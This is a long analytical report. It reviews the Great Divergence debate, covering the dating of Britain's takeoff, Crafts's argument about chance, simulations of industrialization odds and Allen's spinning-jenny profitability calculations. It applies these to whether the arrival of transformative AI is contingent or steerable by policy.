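# What the Great Divergence debate implies about the contingency of transformative AI

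## The Great Divergence debate and the question it raises about AI

The Great Divergence is the opening of a large gap in income and productivity between north-west Europe and Asia. Most economic historians now put its beginning at about 1700, and by the late nineteenth century the gap was vast. According to estimates in Nicholas Crafts's *Industrialization* (2014), China's share of the world's industrial output fell from about 33 per cent in 1750 to 12.5 per cent in 1880, while Britain's rose from about 2 per cent to 23 per cent.

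Historians disagree about why sustained industrial growth began in Britain and not in France, the Netherlands or China, and about how easily events could have gone differently. Whether governments can alter the course of artificial intelligence similarly depends on whether the technology requires conditions that someone could change, or whether economic pressure would produce it anyway.

### What changed in Britain

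Between about 1700 and 1850 British manufacturers moved much of their production from hands to machines and from wood to coal. The cotton industry led this change. James Hargreaves perfected the spinning jenny, a machine that let one worker spin many threads at once, in the late 1760s, and in 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, which spun cotton by water power. In the same year James Watt patented a separate condenser that let steam engines use far less fuel. Ironmasters had meanwhile been learning to smelt with coke, which is made from coal, instead of charcoal, and Abraham Darby had succeeded in 1709.

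Some of these inventions mattered much more than others. Textiles account for 43 per cent of England's measured gain in efficiency between the 1780s and the 1860s, according to figures by the economic historian Gregory Clark, which van Neuss (2015) reproduces in *Why did the Industrial Revolution Start in Britain?* Iron, steel and coal mining together account for very little. Steam, though it is the emblem of the period, had its largest effect between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after Watt's patent. Crafts estimates that it added 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity before 1830, when water still drove more of British industry than steam did.

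Unlike in earlier booms, population and income per head rose together in this period. In most earlier economies the stock of land was fixed, so population growth wiped out any gain in income, as Thomas Malthus described. Britain escaped this slowly. Stephen Broadberry, an economic historian at Oxford, estimates that British income per head grew by 0.19 per cent a year between 1700 and the 1750s, while population grew by 0.30 per cent. In his *Dating the Great Divergence* (2020), both rates rise over the next half-century, to 0.44 per cent for income per head and 0.77 per cent for population. By 1850 Britain had far more people than in 1700, and their average income was nearly twice as high.

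Economists call the start of sustained, self-reinforcing growth a takeoff. W. W. Rostow, who popularized the term in 1960, described a sudden leap led by iron and cotton, a view Crafts flatly rejects. The British takeoff changed the economy's direction, but the change looked modest for decades.

### Pomeranz and the Yangzi Delta

For much of the twentieth century, many historians treated the Industrial Revolution as the last stage of a long European rise. O'Brien (2010), in *Ten Years of Debate on the Origins of the Great Divergence*, traces this view to Karl Marx and above all to Max Weber, who looked for the cause in old differences of religion, law and government. On this view, Europe had been pulling ahead for centuries while Asia stagnated.

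Kenneth Pomeranz's *The Great Divergence* (2000) reopened the question. Pomeranz, a historian of China, had meant to write an introductory chapter summarizing Europe's early advantages, but he lost faith in them as he read. One problem was that comparing Britain with the Chinese average meant comparing a rich region with an area the size of a continent. Pomeranz instead compared England with the Yangzi Delta, the wealthy region around present-day Shanghai, which had about 20 million people in 1600, roughly as many as France.

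Historians had usually asked why the Yangzi Delta failed to become England, but Pomeranz also asked why England had not become another Yangzi Delta, a prosperous commercial economy full of handicraft workers that was running short of land and fuel. He argued that England relieved these shortages with coal, whose rapid expansion he thought partly a matter of luck, and with goods from the Americas that would otherwise have needed English fields and forests. He called the divergence "late and contingent".

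Andre Gunder Frank and other historians working in California were reaching similar conclusions, and colleagues came to call them the California School. Their shared claim was that the richest parts of Asia kept level with the richest parts of Europe until about 1800. (The phrase "Great Divergence" usually goes to Pomeranz's credit, though van Neuss gives it to the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who used it in 1996.)

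### Moving the date to about 1700

That claim was quantitative, but the California School had little data to test it. Other researchers have since used tax rolls, parish registers, customs records, farm accounts and, in China, local gazetteers to build historical national accounts, which estimate a past economy's total output. Broadberry and Zhai (2025) make the fullest recent comparison in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*.

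They find that the leading region of eleventh-century China, around the capital Kaifeng, had more than twice Britain's income per head. The Yangzi Delta later stayed ahead of Britain until the end of the seventeenth century. The Dutch overtook the Delta after 1600, but the Delta had nearly caught up by mid-century. Around 1700 the Delta began a long decline, just as Britain's population and income began to grow together. So the California School was right about rough parity but dated its end about a century too late. Pomeranz has accepted the earlier date.

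To find out what lay behind these paths, Broadberry and Zhai use growth accounting, a method that splits growth into a part due to more inputs and a part due to using them better:

growth of income per head = weighted growth of inputs per head + growth of total factor productivity

The inputs are days worked, education, capital and land, each weighted by roughly its share of costs. Total factor productivity growth is the income growth that these inputs don't account for. For Britain between the 1690s and the 1830s, the weights are 0.4 for days worked and 0.2 for each of the others. Days worked per person grew by 0.19 per cent a year, education by 0.09 and capital by 0.21, while land per person shrank by 0.52. The weighted sum is 0.03 per cent a year. Income per head grew by 0.34 per cent a year, so productivity accounts for 0.31 percentage points, nearly all of the growth.

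| Britain | Income per head (% a year) | Inputs per head | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1340s–1400s | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1400s–1450s | −0.08 | 0.28 | −0.35 |
| 1450s–1640s | −0.03 | 0.16 | −0.19 |
| 1640s–1690s | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 1690s–1830s | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 1830s–1860s | 1.11 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

British productivity was therefore rising for more than a century before the spinning jenny. In China it rose under the Northern Song dynasty, between the 980s and the 1120s, and then mostly fell under the Ming and the Qing, both in the Yangzi Delta and in the country as a whole. The exception was the change of dynasty in the seventeenth century, when war killed about a quarter of the population and left more land for each survivor.

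Productivity here means the output that measured inputs don't explain, so it includes the effects of new trade routes, better finance and workers leaving farming as well as new machines. The Chinese estimates also use counts of book titles as a proxy for education and assume that capital kept pace with output. Chinese productivity growth was small in every period, so an error in these proxies could change its sign. The fall in Chinese income per head is better supported, and it is consistent with other researchers' finding that Chinese grain markets were becoming less integrated under the Qing.

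Some of the remaining disagreement over dates arises because scholars use one name for two events. In the preface to a later edition of *The Great Divergence*, Pomeranz distinguishes between when Europe's richest regions overtook China's and when any economy first achieved rapid, lasting growth. He accepts that the overtaking came in the 1700s but attributes it mainly to falling incomes in China, and he dates lasting growth to after 1800. Jack Goldstone, another member of the California School, holds that nothing in Britain before 1800 differed in kind from earlier booms that faded. Broadberry replies that even on Goldstone's much more pessimistic view of English farming, income per head grew by 0.20 per cent a year in the later eighteenth century while population grew by 0.77 per cent, and that the two had not grown together in earlier booms.

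Pomeranz points out that the late date rules out Confucianism, climate or a European monopoly on secure property as the decisive cause, because the gap should then have opened much sooner. But a late gap can still have early causes. Broadberry and Zhai trace Britain's path back to the Black Death of the 1340s, after which Britain and the Netherlands, almost alone in Europe, kept their income gains when population recovered. They pulled ahead more because their economies shrank less often than because they grew faster. If the divergence had come from a few lucky decades, it would have been easy to prevent. The 350 years of preparation make it look harder to prevent, but they hardly prove it was inevitable, since only two small countries went through them.

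### Four explanations

Van Neuss sorts the proposed causes of the Industrial Revolution into seven groups, including population, farming and consumer demand. Four explanations are most useful for thinking about AI because each depends on a condition with a plausible modern counterpart.

Robert Allen's explanation concerns factor prices, the prices of labour, capital and energy relative to one another. In a VoxEU column on why the Industrial Revolution was British, he argues that wages in Britain were unusually high and energy unusually cheap, so machines that burned coal to save labour were profitable there and almost nowhere else. Economists use the term "induced innovation" for the general idea that inventors work on saving whatever is expensive.

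E. A. Wrigley's explanation centres on coal, but emphasises physical limits more than prices. Before coal, nearly all heat and most motive power came from plants, as firewood, food and fodder, so a fixed area of land limited the energy supply. In a VoxEU column on the energy revolution, Wrigley argues that growth was bound to stall under those conditions, and that only coal, together with an engine that could turn its heat into motion, removed the limit.

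Others point to institutions, meaning the laws and political arrangements under which people trade and invest. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) argue in *The Rise of Europe* that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who used their wealth to tighten the checks on royal power in places where kings already faced real ones. Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong make a related argument that wars between Europe's many rival states drove industry into walled cities where labour was expensive and capital cheap.

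Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues that the decisive factor was a culture of knowledge in which scientists, engineers and skilled craftsmen shared what they learned and applied it to practical problems. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025), he holds that inventions keep following one another only when people understand why they work.

More than one of these explanations could be right. Allen's depends on cheap coal as much as Wrigley's does, and Crafts thinks Allen and Mokyr may each explain part of the same process.

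### The question for AI

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence, this time between the countries that lead in AI and the rest. That question is about who would gain from an AI takeoff. A separate question is whether a takeoff depends on anything that could turn out differently, and discussing it requires defining a few terms.

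Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic funder, introduced this definition in 2016. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) complain in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, with some justification, that nobody has said precisely what would count as a comparable change. AI that did most of the work now done in offices, laboratories and factories would clearly qualify, and a phone app that translates menus would not.

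An outcome is contingent if it depended on conditions that could easily have been different. A couple who met because a train was late have a contingent marriage. An outcome is convergent if the same pressures lead to it from many starting points. People who cut across the corner of a lawn will wear a bare track there, whoever they are. An outcome is steerable if it is contingent on something that a government or another actor can change on purpose, with a foreseeable effect. The speed of cars in a side street is steerable because a council can lay speed bumps and know roughly what will happen. The marriage was contingent but not steerable, because nobody could have arranged it by delaying trains. Much of what is contingent in history is also not steerable, so knowing that it was contingent doesn't help a policymaker.

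Each explanation of the British case raises two questions. If the explanation is right, what would have stopped the takeoff or moved it to another time or place? And does frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the day and the work of building them, depend on the same kind of condition?

If Allen is right, lower British wages or more expensive coal would have kept the jenny and the steam engine off the market, and the corresponding question for AI is where replacing people with machines is profitable. On Wrigley's account, Britain would have stalled without accessible coal, so the parallel in AI would be an input that few possess, most obviously advanced chips. The institutional explanation points to laws and rivalry between states, while Mokyr's points to ideas, skilled people, and how freely both move. If AI depends on a condition that a government can control, it can be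 steered to that extent. If no such condition is found, a country that holds back will mostly change who builds the technology and when.

This report first distinguishes the ways the takeoff could have gone "otherwise", because a takeoff that was certain to come might still have come later, somewhere else or in another form. It then tests each explanation in turn, starting with factor prices and moving on to coal, institutions and knowledge. A replacement test covers how soon someone else would have done the same thing had the leader dropped out, and a policy test covers whether governments have ever deliberately changed the course of a technology. An estimate for AI is worth attempting only after these questions are answered.

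## Deciding what could have been otherwise: whether, when, where or how

Someone who calls the Industrial Revolution contingent could mean any of four things. The boldest claim is that sustained growth might never have begun anywhere. Two more modest claims are that growth would have begun a century or two later, or that another country would have led. The fourth is that the date and country mattered little, but industry could have taken a different form, with other products, other machines and other people in charge.

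Whether, when, where and how industrialization happened may not have been equally contingent. O'Brien's *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?* describes Britain's economic supremacy as relatively short-lived, because other Western economies soon reached similar levels of income and productivity. If so, which country industrialized first mattered less than whether any did. But the later economies could copy British machines, so their success doesn't show that they would have industrialized without Britain.

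How much timing matters depends on the timescale used to judge it. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Culture and the Great Escape*, measures the Industrial Revolution against roughly a million years of human existence and finds that England's takeoff came only 0.02 per cent earlier than China's. That gap is 200 years, or about eight generations of Chinese peasants.

People often confuse these questions when they talk about AI. A company may defend its work by saying that a rival would otherwise build the same thing. Even if that is true, the rival might build it five years later or more carefully.

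### One event and many possible causes

Crafts (1975) argued that the question "why was England first?" was unanswerable and, in any case, badly put. He made the argument in *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, a working paper that he published in revised form in 1977.

Crafts first narrowed the question. Many historians gave cotton the leading role, and one of them, Ralph Davis, traced the whole change to two "decisive" inventions, the spinning jenny and the water frame. The question then becomes why these two machines appeared in England and not in France. This assumes that France would have had the first industrial revolution if it had had the machines first. Crafts spelled out that assumption, which some historians would reject.

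A scientist might look for a general law under which certain conditions always produce an industrial revolution. Nobody has found one, and history ran this experiment once, without controls. The usual fallback is regression, a statistical method for estimating how much each of several causes contributes to an outcome. Here the equation would be:

Y = a + b₁X₁ + … + bₙXₙ + e

Y is the date of the decisive inventions and a is a constant. The Xs are the proposed causes, such as high wages or cheap coal. Each b measures how far its cause moves the date, and e is the error term, which covers everything else. Estimating even one b takes several cases, and there is only one first industrial revolution. Adding the countries that followed in the nineteenth century doesn't help much, because they were imitating Britain and because the proposed causes tend to occur together.

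Crafts found the equation useful even though nobody could estimate it. One use was to show that some of the b coefficients might have the opposite sign from the one historians assume. Historians praise certain features of the English economy because England had them and industrialized first, but some of those features may have held it back.

The error term matters more. It could reflect ignorance, meaning that England was bound to win for reasons historians haven't yet found, or it could reflect real chance, in which case the same conditions could have produced a range of dates, only one of which occurred. Crafts thought historians had neglected the second reading, although most of their accounts of invention fitted it. Inventors search harder when the rewards are larger, and existing knowledge limits what they can find, but nobody can predict who will succeed or when. British ironmasters,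 for example, spent half a century looking for a better way to make wrought iron with coal.

Crafts drew an analogy with football. In January 1933 Walsall, a lower-league club, knocked Arsenal out of the FA Cup 2–0, though Arsenal won the league that season. The result does not show that Walsall was the better team, in the sense that it would have won most of a long series of matches. A good reporter could still explain how Walsall won that afternoon, and he thought historians could do the same for England.

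Luck can also compound. Making one decisive invention may greatly raise a country's chance of making the next, so Britain's obvious lead in 1790 doesn't show that it was the favourite in 1740.

Crafts had some reason to consider France a serious contender. He reproduced Rostow's estimates that total output rose by 69 per cent in France and 67 per cent in Britain between 1700 and 1780. By 1780 France was using 11 million pounds of cotton a year to Britain's 7.4 million, and making more than twice as much iron. But France had nearly three times as many people, so Britain used more cotton and made more iron per head. In the first half of the eighteenth century France granted more patents than England, and at least twice, in the 1740s and 1750s, French inventors came very close to inventing the spinning jenny.

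Crafts separated "why England?" from "why the eighteenth century?" In 1700, it may have been almost certain that someone would make the decisive inventions by 1800, even if no particular country was certain to. Causes shared by much of Europe could then explain the timing, and chance could explain much of why England came first. Historians who merge the two questions look for French failings to explain what may have been bad luck. Crafts also expected that a French industrial revolution would have led to a "somewhat different, (not inferior)" economy, because France had different comparative advantages.

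He was attacking the mistake of inferring necessity from success. He quoted the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's complaint about Rostow, who held that growth started because its preconditions were complete, and took the start of growth as evidence that they were.

Crafts said that the Industrial Revolution was not a pure accident and that France was not necessarily the likelier winner. But he went too far when he wrote that we can learn nothing from the result about the odds beforehand. Suppose a historian starts out thinking two views equally likely, one that England had an 80 per cent chance of winning and the other that it had a 20 per cent chance. Once England has won, the historian should put 80 per cent on the first view. A single result is therefore evidence about the odds, though weak evidence. We dismiss Walsall's win only because we can also judge Arsenal by the 42 league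 matches it played that season. Rostow replied that historians could still look for conditions that made England the likelier winner. That seems right, provided they don't treat the victory itself as proof of those conditions.

### Replaying history by simulation

In *Why England?*, Voigtländer and Voth (2006) tried to make up for the lack of repeated trials in history. They built a model economy with random harvests and ran it 1,000 times.

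The model has two sectors, farming and manufacturing. People buy food first and spend a growing share of their income on manufactured goods once they have enough to eat. A good harvest raises incomes, so people buy more manufactures and invest in more kinds of machine. A wider range of machines makes everyone who uses them more productive, so a run of good years can start self-sustaining growth. Population growth works against this, because more people have to share the same land and machines. Growth lasts only if capital accumulates faster than the population grows.

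The simulations start from England in 1700, when 23 per cent of workers outside services were in manufacturing. Voigtländer and Voth took the size of the harvest shocks from English real wages between 1600 and 1780, and the link between capital and productivity from estimates for 1700 to 1860. Each run covers 150 years, and the main measure of success is manufacturing's share of the workforce in 1850.

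The real Britain did better than most of the simulated ones, many of which ended up as much as a third poorer or less industrial. Voigtländer and Voth attribute this partly to good harvests in the 1740s. In the simulations, France starts with 16 per cent of its workers in manufacturing and suffers larger shocks. It reaches 36.5 per cent on average, against about 49 per cent in the typical British run, and its chance of industrializing faster than Britain is below 25 per cent. China starts at 11 per cent and usually gets poorer, and its best run is worse than every British one.

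If these results are right, England was the country most likely to industrialise first, and France had a real but smaller chance, somewhat less than one in four. Crafts's doubts still apply to France but hardly to China.

Voigtländer and Voth then changed one British condition at a time to see which mattered:

| Simulated Britain, 1700–1850 | Income per head (% a year) | Population (% a year) | Workers in manufacturing, 1850 (%) |
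|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.34 | 0.57 | 49.1 |
| With China's birth rate | −0.15 | 0.12 | 4.6 |
| With China's starting levels | 0.13 | −0.08 | 28.2 |
| Without poor relief | 0.33 | 0.56 | 48.4 |

Birth rates matter most in the simulation. In the simulated England, people marry later when times are hard, so births fall and living standards hold up. The simulated Chinese have children at a constant net rate of 4 per cent a year, and hunger removes most of the increase. Voigtländer and Voth based that rate on the highest fertility seen in China just before its birth rates began to fall, long after 1700. They calculate that, without harvest shocks, an economy that started where China did could industrialize only if its population grew by no more than about 0.6 per cent a year. For one that started where Britain did, the limit was 3.7 per cent, still below the rate assumed for China. The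 assumed birth rate therefore almost determines China's outcome before any harvest shocks occur, although Voigtländer and Voth were generous to China elsewhere, for instance in estimating its starting income.

A more general weakness of such simulations is that they can test only the causes built into them. *What Can We Learn from a Race with One Runner?* is a comment on a related model by Foreman-Peck and Zhou, in which late marriage is the only source of growth apart from random shocks. When Foreman-Peck and Zhou remove the effect of late marriage, growth almost vanishes, because the model has almost no other source of it. Voigtländer and Voth's model includes starting wealth, farm productivity and poor relief as well as birth rates, but not coal, science or property law. The figure of 25 per cent is therefore France's chance if those omitted factors made no difference between the two countries.

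The evidence on marriage is disputed. Dennison and Ogilvie, in *Does the European Marriage Pattern Explain Economic Growth?*, examined 4,705 demographic observations from 39 European countries and found that the most extreme forms of the pattern, with late marriage and many people never marrying, were associated with economic stagnation. A reply, *The European Marriage Pattern and Its Measurement*, argues that the pattern should be measured by how marriage responds to economic change rather than by age at marriage. That responsiveness is closer to the mechanism in the simulation, but Dennison and Ogilvie also found no evidence that the pattern helped economies by adjusting population to economic trends. The model's most influential assumption is therefore one of its least secure, and I would trust the ranking of the three countries more than the exact odds.

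### The date to which history is rewound

An estimate of how likely history was to go differently means little unless it states a starting date. Voigtländer and Voth start in 1700, and a different date would give different odds. In the eleventh century, when the richest part of China was far ahead, Britain would have seemed very unlikely to industrialize first. By 1790, with cotton mills at work in Lancashire, it would have seemed by far the most likely country to do so.

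Court (2020) reviewed recent data and the main explanations in *A reassessment of the Great Divergence debate* and concluded that the divergence was never inevitable but became increasingly likely. He sorts the causes into biogeography (a region's climate, plants and animals), culture and institutions, and the chance events and circumstances of a particular period. According to the paper's summary, these explanations are compatible because the relative importance of each group changed over time. Why it changed remains an open question.

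Some disagreements among historians look less serious in this light. A historian who says that Europe's lead was still in doubt in 1500 doesn't contradict one who thinks it was secure by 1780.

"Ever more likely" is a weaker finding than it sounds, because anything that happens has become certain by the time it happens. Walsall's victory, for example, looked much more probable with a minute left than at kick-off. It is more useful to know how early Britain's odds rose and which events raised them. If they rose mainly after the Black Death, the causes are old and deep, but if they jumped in the 1760s, a few inventors deserve more attention.

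AI policymakers need to know what can still be changed today. A different decision fifteen years ago might have sent the technology down another path, but nobody can make that decision now. Policymakers also have reason to act quickly, since a condition that a government can still change this year may be beyond its control in five years.

### Five developers: an invented example

A small calculation shows why "who" and "when" need separate answers. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that five developers are trying to build transformative AI and that each succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year, which means roughly a one-in-ten chance in any given year, however long it has already been trying. If they work independently, their rates add up, and the average wait for the first success is:

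expected wait = 1 / (sum of the developers' rates)

With five developers the sum is 0.5, so the expected wait is two years.

| Case | Combined rate | Expected wait (years) | Chance of no success within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers | 0.5 | 2 | 0.7% |
| One drops out | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.8% |
| Everyone's rate halves | 0.25 | 4 | 8.2% |

Losing one developer delays transformative AI by six months. Halving the rate of all five, perhaps through a chip shortage or a rule that binds them all, delays it by two years, so shared conditions matter more here than any one leader. None of these changes has much effect on whether transformative AI is developed, since even in the slowest case the chance that at least one developer succeeds within ten years is above 90%.

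A developer's estimated effect is larger once we know it won. After one developer has succeeded, the other four still have a combined rate of 0.4, so the runner-up arrives 2.5 years later on average. In that race, the winner therefore brought the technology forward by an average of 2.5 years. But before the race each developer had a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected effect was a fifth of 2.5 years, which is the half-year in the table. An inventor's biographer is right to use the larger figure, but a regulator deciding whether to restrain one company, without knowing who will win, should use the smaller one.

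The result depends on the five being equal. If one has a rate of 0.3 and the others 0.05 each, the expected wait is still two years, but without the leader it becomes five. Halving everyone's rate would raise it only to four, so this leader matters more than the shared conditions. The result also depends on the five being independent. If the others learn from the leader, its absence slows them all, but if its staff and chips would move to a rival, its absence may cause almost no delay. Measured lags between AI developers can help show which case is closest to the truth.

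The arithmetic also doesn't account for the form transformative AI takes. If one of the five is much more careful than the rest, removing it could be a serious loss even though it changes the date by six months.

An event can have a large effect on the date even if nobody can bring it about on purpose. Treating "contingent" as "steerable" is the most common mistake on the hopeful side of the debate, as inferring necessity from success is on the fatalistic side. A stock-market crash might halve every developer's rate, and an unexpected discovery might double it, but no government can plan its AI policy around either. Good harvests in the 1740s probably helped the real Britain into its lead, and no minister could have produced them. Parliament did control poor relief, but removing it from the simulation lowers manufacturing's share of the workforce in 1850 only from 49.1 to 48.4 per cent.

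## The factor-price test: where does it pay to automate?

Robert Allen argues that labour-saving machines became profitable in Britain first because British wages were high relative to the prices of energy and capital. Developing a machine takes years and money, and people have little reason to spend either on something nobody will buy. Allen therefore concludes that someone will invent a machine in the country where it is profitable to use.

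In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, Allen (2007) compared wages with the yearly cost of owning capital goods, which is their price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which they wear out. At the end of the Middle Ages, this ratio was about the same in England and France. By the eighteenth century, it was as much as two and a half times higher in England. For India, he could calculate it only for Pune in 1819, where it was lower than in France.

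### The spinning jenny as an investment

Allen's test case is the spinning jenny, a machine so simple that it needed no new science. Hargreaves, an illiterate weaver, in effect ran a row of spindles off one spinning wheel. A wheel cost about a shilling, and a jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70. One woman operated either, so the jenny raised capital per spinner about seventyfold.

The first buyers were women who spun at home for merchants, who paid them by the amount they spun. Allen worked out the rate of return, r, at which the labour saved over the machine's ten-year life would just cover its price:

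price of the jenny = Σ (w × ΔL − m) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over years t = 1 to 10

Here w is a spinner's pay for a full day, ΔL is the number of days' work saved each year, and m is yearly maintenance, which Allen set at a tenth of the price. The days saved are:

ΔL = Y × D × (1 − 1/P)

Y is the number of working days in a year, which is 250. D is the share of a full day that a typical woman spent spinning, which Allen put at 40 per cent because many spinners had families and other work. P is her output per hour with a jenny compared with a wheel, and his most likely value is 3. A woman who had spun the equivalent of 100 full days a year could therefore make the same yarn in 33, saving about 67 days.

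In a later defence, *Spinning their Wheels* (2018), Allen assumes that a good full-time spinner made a pound of yarn a day and earned 8d for it (eight old pence, at 12 to the shilling) during the first two-thirds of the century. His original calculation uses a more cautious 6¼d, which the agricultural writer Arthur Young recorded in the late 1780s, when machines may already have been pushing spinners' pay down.

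| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a 24-spindle jenny | 840d | 2,800 sous |
| Spinner's pay for a full day | 6¼d | 9 sous |
| Price in days' pay | 134 | 311 |
| Labour saved per year | 417d | 600 sous |
| Maintenance per year | 84d | 280 sous |
| Net saving per year | 333d | 320 sous |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments at the time yielded about 15 per cent, so the jenny was a very good purchase in England and a poor one in France. Using 8d instead of 6¼d raises the English return to about 53 per cent. For India, Allen found a return of −5.2 per cent, though he had to estimate both the price of a jenny there and a woman's wage. Bengal spun about 85 million pounds of cotton a year in the mid-eighteenth century, when Britain imported only about 3 million, so the jenny was unprofitable in India because spinners' wages were low, not because the market was small.

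Several of the inputs are guesses. Allen found prices only for workshop jennies with 60 to 80 spindles and halved them to estimate the price of a small one. The maintenance cost comes from a hand-operated spinning machine that Indian planners promoted in the 1950s. He therefore varied the two least certain values, D and P, and got returns of 12 to 59 per cent in England and −22 to 15 per cent in France.

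Adoption fits these results. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all of them in factories with state aid. The French knew about the machine. John Holker, an English exile and French inspector of manufactures, had sent his son to Lancashire for one in 1771, and the government promoted copies of it.

Allen's argument from relative prices explains why the jenny spread in England better than it explains why Hargreaves built it. Allen doubts that the jenny cost more than £500 to develop, and on the English figures above, about 360 jennies would have saved that much in a year. But Hargreaves received little of this money. He had sold jennies before he patented the design, and his attorney advised him that he would lose in court. People also sometimes invent machines that don't pay. Someone in thirteenth-century China built a hemp-spinning machine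 that later fell out of use, and the French state financed a steam tractor that had no commercial future. By Crafts's account, French inventors nearly arrived at the jenny in the 1740s and 1750s, although Allen thinks it would have lost money in France.

### Fewer days or more yarn

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011) point out in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution* that Allen's formula assumes a spinner makes 100 pounds of yarn a year both on a wheel and after she buys a jenny. With the jenny, she works 33 days instead of 100, and the machine stands idle for the rest of the year. A woman who had spent months of earnings on a jenny would more plausibly have kept working 100 days and sold three times as much yarn.

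If she does, the jenny lets her earn pay for 200 extra pounds of yarn a year, and the returns rise to 139 per cent in England and 54 per cent in France, both far above 15 per cent. Gragnolati and colleagues concluded that the price of labour relative to capital can't explain why French spinners didn't buy jennies.

Allen replied the same year in *The Spinning Jenny* (2011). He defended his assumption by arguing that spinners worked only until they reached a target level of consumption, and he pointed out that even with constant hours the machine remained much more profitable in England than in France. He also rebuilt the model to include cleaning the raw cotton, carding it (combing it into a loose strand) and winding the finished yarn. By his figures, a pound of yarn took 2.07 days of work, including one day of spinning. A jenny that triples the speed of spinning cuts the total to 1.40 days,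 so a woman who does every step herself makes 48 per cent more yarn in the same time, not 200 per cent more.

In 2018 Allen accepted that constant hours were the more realistic assumption. He reported that the rebuilt model still made the jenny profitable in England but not in France. A rough calculation with the prices in the table above agrees with him:

| What the spinner does after buying a jenny | England | France |
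|---|---|---|
| Spins the same amount in fewer days (Allen) | 38% | 2.5% |
| Works the same days and spins more (Gragnolati and colleagues) | 139% | 54% |
| Works the same days, but also cards and winds (rough calculation) | 22% | Loss |

In the last case, ten years of extra French earnings would cover only about half the price of the machine. But this case again assumes that the jenny runs for only about 24 days a year, because its owner also has to clean and card the cotton. If she could buy cotton that was already carded, she could use the machine more, and the French return would rise back towards 54 per cent. The return is higher in England on every assumption, but whether the jenny would have paid in France depends on how French women divided up the work as much as on their wages.

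### What spinners earned

Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, collected records of hand spinners' earnings in Britain and found no high-wage economy in spinning. If they are right, the workers in Allen's leading example of expensive labour were cheap to employ.

Allen replied that they had measured earnings without knowing how many hours the women worked. Some of their evidence also came from spinning schools and poor relief, where the spinners were beginners or people who could not support themselves. He had always assumed that a typical spinner earned only 40 per cent of a full-time wage, or 3.2d a day on average, and their figures match that from 1730 onwards. He also rejected the idea that low pay encouraged mechanisation, because the jenny replaced women's labour and so saved less money when women earned less.

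In their rejoinder, *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider added 1,726 observations and found the same low earnings. They doubted that poor women had chosen to work short days, and thought that many spun full time whenever they could get fibre. They also argued that hours didn't matter to the merchants, who paid by the pound. The incentive to invent should have come from a rise in that piece rate, and their data show no rise around 1760.

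The argument about hours matters less than either side suggests, because the saving in Allen's original formula depends on a full day's pay multiplied by the share of the day worked. A woman who earns 8d for a full day but works 40 per cent of the time averages 3.2d a day, the same as a woman who works all day for 3.2d. If both work the same number of days a year, a jenny saves them the same amount of money.

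The amount a woman could spin in a day matters more. Allen supported his figure of a pound a day with Richard Guest's 1823 account of the cotton trade. Humphries and Schneider point out that in Guest's account, three adults took 14 days to prepare and spin 12 pounds of yarn. If half of that labour was spinning, a spinner made 0.57 pounds a day. Thomas Jefferson set enslaved women to spin to establish how much they could do, and his records show only half a pound of cotton a day. Guest's prices and times imply pay of about 5d a day. In the version of the calculation that includes carding, this lowers the English return to about 16 per cent, barely enough to justify buying the machine.

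Nobody has examined the French half of the comparison as closely. Humphries and Schneider say that rescuing Allen's argument would require records of actual payments to French spinners, rather than the claims of travellers like Young. Until someone finds such records, it is reasonable to believe that a jenny cost more days' pay in France than in England, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

They also explain the machine's purpose differently. An eighteenth-century observer wrote that adults found the early jenny awkward, while children of nine to twelve handled it with ease. On this view, the jenny was attractive because it let cheap workers produce as much as more expensive ones. Adopting it for that reason would still be a response to prices, specifically to the difference between an adult's pay and a child's.

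### Sixty years of waiting

Allen also tried to explain why mechanical spinning came in the eighteenth century and not earlier. In *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* (2013), he calculated the return a jenny would have earned at various dates if one had existed. The return was always below 3 per cent before 1700, jumped to 20 per cent in 1700 and reached about 33 per cent by the middle of the century. It rose because the growing wool industry needed more spinners, whose full-time pay went from a third of a building labourer's wage to two-thirds.

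The evidence for that rise is thin. Humphries and Schneider count only six estimates of spinners' pay behind Allen's series for 1588 to 1750. Allen also used a figure of 12d a day for the early 1770s, which made wages peak at about the same time as the great inventions, but he has since dropped it. Without it, his series is flat from 1750 to 1779.

If Allen's numbers are correct, a jenny would have been worth buying for about sixty years before Hargreaves built one. High wages may have been necessary for the invention, but they don't explain why it came in the 1760s rather than the 1710s. Chance, or some other cause, may have had a large influence on the timing.

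### Evidence from other machines and places

In *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2016) looks for the same pattern in weaving, the next step after spinning in making cloth. Spinning factories produced so much yarn in the 1780s that demand for hand weavers soared. He argues that weavers' high wages relative to the cost of machinery then led inventors to perfect the power loom. Automating one task can thus make the neighbouring task more expensive, and so more worthwhile to automate.

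Such cases share a weakness, since mechanisation can be a cause of high wages as well as a result of them. *Italy and the Industrial Revolution* compares rural workers, since early factories were mostly in the countryside, and finds that English labour cost only 10 per cent more than Italian labour in 1650 but 150 per cent more in 1800. Much of the gap therefore opened while England was mechanising, so it is hard to say which caused the other. In nineteenth-century France, according to *The impact of mechanisation on wages and employment*, industries with many workers and high wages were more likely to go on to adopt steam, as Allen would expect. But the industries that adopted it then employed more people at higher pay than those that didn't.

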